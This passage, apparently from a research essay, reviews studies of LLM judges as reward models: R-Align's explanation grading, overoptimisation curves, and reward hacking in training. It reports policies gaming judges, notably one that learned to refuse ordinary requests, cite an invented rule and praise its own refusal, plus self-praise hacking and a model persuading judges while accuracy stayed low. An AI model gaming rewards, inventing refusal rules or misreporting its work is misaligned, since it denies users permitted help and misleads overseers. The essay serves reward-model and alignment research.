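| Reasons replaced with opposite ones | −0.40 | −0.40 | −3.00 |

The second judge no longer gives padding as a merit in its reasons, so length no longer affects its verdict through them. But length still affects the verdict directly, as much as before, and better reasons alone can't remove that effect.

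Researchers could run this test on the models that Wang, Liu and colleagues compared: the base model, the outcome-only version and the version with graded reasons. They would also need a version whose reasons are graded against human critiques of other comparisons, to check whether the content of the critiques matters. They could also test particular reasons with edits like those in *RewardExplainer*. If a judge gives a fake citation as its reason for rejecting a response, replacing the citation with a real one should make the judge more favourable to that response.

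Finally, each version could give verdicts without writing reasons. If the version trained with graded reasons lost its advantage, the benefit would come from the written reasoning. If it kept the advantage, training would have changed what the verdict draws on directly. A judge's internal activations probably contain plenty of useful information. *Opening LLM Judges* (2026) reports that, across 64 open-weight judges, a small classifier reading the judge's activations agreed with people on adversarial pairs more often than the judge's own verdicts did. It is still unknown whether the judges use that information when they decide.

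## Does the benefit survive training against the reward model?

A benchmark tests a reward model on responses chosen in advance, but a policy in training generates its own and learns to produce more of whatever scores well. Suppose a reward model greatly overrates one in every 1,000 responses. This would hardly affect its accuracy on a benchmark. If a developer uses it to pick the best of 16 responses, the chance that at least one of them is overrated is only 1.6%, but with 1,000 responses it is 63%. Reinforcement learning makes the problem worse because overrated responses become more common with each update.

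The gains from explanations on fixed tests could disappear in training if explanations correct only the reward model errors that benchmarks test for, because the policy could learn to exploit the remaining errors.

### The shape of overoptimisation

*Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) defines overoptimisation as the stage at which raising the reward model's score lowers the true reward. The standard measurements come from *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022), by Gao, Schulman and Hilton at OpenAI. To avoid the cost of human labels, they used a large "gold" reward model in place of people. They had it label 100,000 pairs of responses and trained smaller proxy reward models on those labels. They then optimised a policy's outputs against each proxy and tracked the gold score.

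The gold score rose at first and then fell, even as the proxy's score kept rising. Gao and colleagues described the curves in terms of d, the square root of the KL divergence between the optimised policy and the original one (a measure of how far its outputs have shifted):

picking the best of n: gold score = d · (α − β · d)

reinforcement learning: gold score = d · (α − β · log d)

α sets how steeply the gold score climbs at the start, and β sets how strongly the proxy's errors pull it back down. For best-of-n selection, d follows directly from n. Here are two invented reward models that both have an α of 1:

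| Responses to choose from | d | Gold score, β = 0.2 | Gold score, β = 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 1.35 | 0.99 | 0.80 |
| 1,000 | 2.43 | 1.25 | 0.66 |
| 60,000 | 3.16 | 1.16 | 0.16 |

The two are fairly close with 16 responses and very far apart with 60,000, the most that Gao and colleagues tried. CROME's advantage held with up to 32 responses, where d is only 1.58, so that test covers only the early part of the curve.

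Gao and colleagues attribute β mostly to responses unlike the training data. They give the example of a proxy trained on data where longer answers are always better, which may keep rewarding length well past the point where it helps. An explanation that reduces the proxy's reliance on length should therefore lower β.

But proxies trained on more comparisons also reached higher gold scores and showed less overoptimisation. There was weak evidence that proxies with the same loss on held-out pairs were equally robust, whatever their size and amount of training data. So even if explanations only reduced the number of labels needed, they would still make overoptimisation milder. A benefit that survives optimisation therefore does not prove that the reward model relies on different features.

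Correcting for one spurious feature may not be enough either. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that methods that train a policy directly on comparisons follow the same kind of overoptimisation curve. Correcting for length did not reduce the overoptimisation and may have made it worse.

### Two judges with similar accuracy

Lai, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *R-Align*, compared two generative reward models, RRM-32B and Qwen3-14B, whose accuracies on three benchmarks were within 0.6 points of each other. They then trained a policy against each one, starting from Qwen3-8B. Both policies earned steadily higher rewards, but only the one trained against Qwen3-14B kept improving on independent tests. The one trained against RRM-32B got worse.

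Lai and colleagues looked for the difference in the judges' written reasons. In one of their illustrations, a user says that a presentation went terribly. The judge correctly picks the sympathetic answer over the clinical one, but gives that answer's bulleted list as the reason. They call this spurious correctness, and measure it as the share of a judge's correct verdicts whose reasons do not match a reference explanation. On HelpSteer3, the rate was 59.0% for RRM-32B and 40.0% for Qwen3-14B, with similar gaps on the other two benchmarks.

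These two judges also differ in size and training, so the comparison can't show that bad reasons ruined the policy. A better test is to train the same judge with and without grading its reasons, which is what R-Align does. Its reward is

1 if the verdict is right and the reasons match the reference, otherwise 0

A judge that picks the right response by luck therefore gets no reward. Gemini 3 Pro wrote the reference explanations. For HelpSteer3, it merged comments from several human reviewers. For most of the other data, it was given only the preference label and had to explain it. During training, GPT-OSS-120B graded the judge's reasons by identifying the decisive points in the reference and checking whether the judge had mentioned them.

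The table shows the results on HelpSteer3, in percent.

| Judge | Correct verdicts | Share of correct verdicts with wrong reasons |
|---|---|---|
| 8B, before training | 72.9 | 45.8 |
| 8B, verdicts only | 72.9 | 44.6 |
| 8B, R-Align | 73.1 | 34.6 |
| 14B, before training | 74.1 | 40.0 |
| 14B, verdicts only | 75.5 | 46.9 |
| 14B, R-Align | 76.3 | 29.2 |

Outcome-only training made the 14B judge slightly more accurate but its reasons clearly worse, while R-Align improved both. Other work also found that rationale consistency fell after outcome-only training.

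### What the policies gained

Lai and colleagues then trained a Qwen3-8B policy against each judge and averaged its scores on eight tests. Five of these have answers that a program can check, in mathematics, science, coding and following precise instructions. The other three are chat tests that AI judges grade. Splitting the published scores along this line gives:

| Judge used in training | All eight tests | Five checkable tests | Three chat tests |
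|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting policy) | 53.9 | 57.8 | 47.4 |
| 8B, before training | 58.1 | 57.2 | 59.6 |
| 8B, verdicts only | 57.6 | 53.7 | 64.1 |
| 8B, R-Align | 59.7 | 55.4 | 66.8 |
| 14B, before training | 59.1 | 56.0 | 64.4 |
| 14B, verdicts only | 59.4 | 55.8 | 65.2 |
| 14B, R-Align | 61.7 | 57.0 | 69.5 |

Policies trained against the R-Align judges scored 2.1 points higher than those trained against outcome-only judges at 8B and 2.3 points higher at 14B. All the improvement over the starting policy came from the chat tests. On the checkable tests, every trained policy scored below the starting policy, but the R-Align policies dropped less than the outcome-only ones.

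Gaming explains that smaller loss, worth 1.7 points at 8B and 1.2 at 14B, less well than it explains the rest of the result, because persuasive writing cannot correct a wrong number. But the benefit is small, the paper gives no margins of error for it, and the untrained 8B judge preserved these skills better than either trained version.

The experiment provides little evidence about length, the most common target of reward hacking. In every run, a rule marked a response as losing if it was too much longer than a reference answer, with a limit of 40% to 60% depending on the reference answer's length. The policy therefore had little room to exploit any judge's preference for longer responses.

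### The correlation of 0.947

Lai and colleagues also report that the quality of a judge's reasons predicts how good the policy trained against it will be. Their fidelity score is the share of all comparisons in which the judge gets both the verdict and the reasons right. On HelpSteer3, the 14B R-Align judge gets 76.3% of verdicts right but gives wrong reasons for 29.2% of those, so its fidelity score is 54.0%. The correlation with the policy's average score was 0.947 for fidelity and 0.366 for verdict accuracy alone.

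These correlations are based on only seven judges. If the judges were independent, the 95% intervals would be about 0.68 to 0.99 for fidelity and −0.53 to 0.88 for accuracy, which overlap. But six of the seven are versions of two Qwen3 models, so they are not independent. The seventh, RRM-32B, has good accuracy but gives poor reasons and produced a poor policy. Without it, the correlations calculated from the published scores are close, at about 0.90 for fidelity and 0.81 for accuracy.

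Individual comparisons among the six give mixed results. The two trained 8B judges had almost the same accuracy on HelpSteer3, and the one with better reasons produced the better policy. However, outcome-only training lowered the 14B judge's fidelity from 44.5% to 40.1%, yet its policy did very slightly better.

Another concern is that Gemini 3 Pro both wrote the reference explanations and graded every judge against them. When Gemini was itself tested as a judge, only 5.6% of its correct verdicts on HelpSteer3 counted as spurious. That was the lowest rate of any model, but we would expect a low rate from a model compared with its own explanations. Lai and colleagues checked the grading against human annotators and found good agreement (an F1 score of 0.90), but the check covered only 53 judgments. It also tested only whether Gemini could spot a mismatch with the reference, so it doesn't show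 that the reference gave the right reason.

Some references may well have given the wrong reason. When Gemini had only a label to explain, it was instructed to prefer substantial differences but, if there were none, to explain how tone, brevity or formatting justified the label. If annotators had picked a response for its formatting, the reference could endorse the kind of feature R-Align is supposed to discourage.

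### Other valid reasons

Lai and colleagues concede that strict matching could penalise sound reasons missing from the reference. They argue that this seldom happens, because strong models such as GPT-5 in thinking mode and Gemini 2.5 Pro have very low rates of spurious correctness. They infer that the logic behind good preference data is objective enough for capable models to converge on it.

The GPT-5 result, 11.7% on HelpSteer3, is somewhat informative because it shows that a model from outside Google can match Gemini's reasons. Still, capable models may agree because they share preferences, and their agreement doesn't show that a weaker judge was wrong whenever it gave a different reason.

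Sun and colleagues add that reasons can resemble the reference and still rest on unsupported claims. Their method, DeCert, grades reasons without a reference. Their eight-billion-parameter Qwen judge scored 76.2% on RM-Bench, compared with 72.8% for the R-Align judge of the same size. But the two judges were trained on different data, and Sun and colleagues trained no policies, so it is unclear which kind of grading holds up better when a policy is optimised against the judge.

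### Gaming the grader and gaming the judge

Grading a judge's reasons during training gives it something new to exploit. RM-NLHF's judge, for instance, learned to list many criticisms when only coverage counted. R-Align's grader is instructed to reject invented faults, but it also checks coverage, so it might accept a long list of true but minor remarks. *DeepSeekMath-V2* (2025) addresses a similar problem in a model that looks for errors in mathematical proofs, using a second check on the reported errors to greatly reduce the number of imaginary ones.

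R-Align's judges probably learned more than how to score well with GPT-OSS-120B, which graded them in training, because they also showed the improvement when Gemini graded them afterwards. But both graders relied on Gemini's references. Checking reasons is also hard. In *AdvancedMathBench* (2026), models that verified proofs scored nine points lower on average when the test required a correct explanation as well as a correct verdict.

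The policy can exploit the judge. *One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025) found that superficial content could fool many generative judges, even when they had a reference answer.

Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, provide the most relevant evidence, because they varied how a stronger judge's reasoning was used in training. They trained smaller Qwen3 judges to predict the scores of a gold judge, GPT-OSS-120B, and then trained policies against the smaller judges. Agreement with the gold judge is on a scale where 100 is perfect.

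| Judge | Agreement with gold judge | Policy's gold score in long training |
|---|---|---|
| 14B, gives only a score | 87.8 | rises, then collapses |
| 14B, gives only a score, receives the gold judge's written criteria | 89.7 | rises, then collapses |
| 8B, reasons first, trained only on scores | 86.0 | stays low or collapses |
| 8B, reasons first, learned from the gold judge's reasoning | 89.3 | keeps rising |

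The second and fourth judges agreed with the gold judge almost equally often, yet the policies trained against them had very different outcomes. This supports the third view. Supplying criteria as an input did not prevent reward hacking, but training a judge to produce the gold judge's reasoning completely changed the outcome.

The researchers then read the outputs and found that the most successful policy, built on Llama 3.1 8B, had learned to refuse ordinary requests, cite an invented rule against them and add a favourable assessment of its own refusal. The gold judge gave these outputs high scores, even after the researchers repeatedly changed its instructions. GPT-4.1 also scored them highly. On the creative writing part of Arena-Hard, the policy scored about 90%, above several much stronger models.

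So the smaller judge had learned the gold judge's blind spots along with its reasoning. The same could happen with R-Align, which uses Gemini's explanations as the standard. Policies trained against the other judges also failed, so this result does not show that learning from reasons made the judge easier to exploit. But unlike those failures, this one was not visible in the gold score. R-Align's largest gains were on chat tests graded by AI judges, including Arena-Hard.

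Training a reward model to reason without supervising its reasons seems to offer little protection. In *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models*, Raychev, Lile and Rafailov (2026) trained judges of creative writing to predict a gold judge's verdicts. Judges that reasoned first, and learned from verdicts alone, were more accurate on a fixed test than judges that answered directly. But in seven of eight matched settings, policies trained against the reasoning judges reached a lower peak. They also lost more after the peak, an average of 130 Elo points compared with 60. In a separate run, training against a judge with 79.2% accuracy produced a better policy than training against a later version of the same judge with 82.3% accuracy.

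The two kinds of judge differed in training method as well as format, so the reasoning may not have caused the decline. When Raychev and colleagues asked another AI judge to compare 80 pairs of stories, the supposedly better policies won 42, which is too close to half to be conclusive. No one graded the reasons in these experiments, so the results can't show whether R-Align would have prevented the decline.

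### Longer training and human evaluation

Short training runs can miss reward hacking. In the experiments by Liu and colleagues, the gold score climbed slowly for 700 to 1,000 steps before the policies learned to hack the reward. In *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026) planted one known bias at a time in an AI judge, such as a bonus for self-praise. Hacking began between steps 68 and 478 in six of eight settings and never appeared in the other two. It began sooner when the rewarded habit tended to accompany good answers, as spurious features do. Lai and colleagues' comparison of RRM-32B and Qwen3-14B covers about 150 steps, which looks short even though steps vary in size between studies.

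The final evaluation also has to be independent of the judges used in training. In the study by Wang and colleagues, a policy that had learned to praise itself scored lower on following instructions than one trained without the planted bias (23.7 against 33.3), but higher on Arena-Hard (10.5 against 8.5). *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (2026) calls it circular to evaluate a policy with the same family of judges that trained it, and recommends an unrelated judge, human ratings or a checkable task.

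An unrelated judge may not be enough. In *More Convincing, Not More Correct*, Zhou (2026) trained a model on its own judgments of its mathematics answers. The pass rate rose from 72% to 94% while true accuracy stayed at 20%. Even a panel of judges from three different model families, all of which had to approve an answer, accepted 55% of the errors the model had learned to produce. The remaining options are human judges and tasks with checkable answers. Human comparisons are expensive, but a manageable number, about 780, gives an 80% chance of distinguishing a 55% win rate from an even split.

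On checkable tasks, a developer can also train the policy with true correctness as the reward to see what it might have learned from a perfect judge. In *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?*, Wang (2026) trained a small policy on school mathematics against a three-billion-parameter judge. The judge's acceptance rate rose from 69% to 90%, while the policy's accuracy fell from 61% to 59%. The same training with true correctness as the reward raised accuracy by 5.4 points, so the policy had room to improve, but the judge's errors steered it away from correct answers. Across 12 pairings of policy and judge, the judges that were better at telling right answers from wrong ones at the start were exploited less severely.

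### Which errors the policy exploits

A total score doesn't reveal whether explanations removed an error or just sent the policy to another one. Lyu, Zhao and Qin (2026), in *Which Loopholes Get Found?*, offer a way to predict this before training. They multiply how often the starting policy makes an error by how often the judge accepts it:

exposure = (responses per step) · (share containing the error) · (share of those accepted)

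With 256 responses per step, an error that appears in 1% of them and that the judge accepts 90% of the time is rewarded about 2.3 times per step. An error that appears in 3% of them and that the judge accepts 60% of the time is rewarded about 4.6 times, so the policy should exploit it first even though the judge is better at catching it. In all 12 main runs where exploitation occurred, the policy first exploited the error with the highest exposure (its frequency times its acceptance rate). This was also the error with the highest acceptance rate in only six of those runs. Lyu and colleagues planted the errors in a small policy by fine-tuning, and all the tasks were mathematics, so the rule may work less well for subtle faults of style.

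If the benefit survives training against the reward model, explanations will help most when they target errors the policy already makes often. Annotators' explanations of rare mistakes could raise the reward model's benchmark accuracy without fixing the first flaw the policy exploits.

A decisive experiment would compare four judges built on the same model. The first would learn from verdicts alone and the second from R-Align's reward. The third would learn from verdicts, but with the reward withheld from a random selection of correct verdicts, as many as R-Align rejects. This would test whether the content of the reasons matters or only the stricter reward. The fourth would learn from verdicts on enough extra comparisons to match R-Align's accuracy. Each judge would then train several policies for well over 1,000 steps, with and without the rule on length, while people compared the outputs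 at regular intervals.

Before training, the developer would also measure the exposure of a list of known errors. After training, an editor would remove one suspect feature at a time from the policies' outputs to measure how much of each policy's gain in score depended on it. If the policies trained against the second and fourth judges declined at the same point and exploited the same errors, the graded reasons would have had the same effect as extra labels. If the R-Align policies kept improving for longer by human judgment and eventually exploited different errors, the reasons would have changed what the judge relies on.
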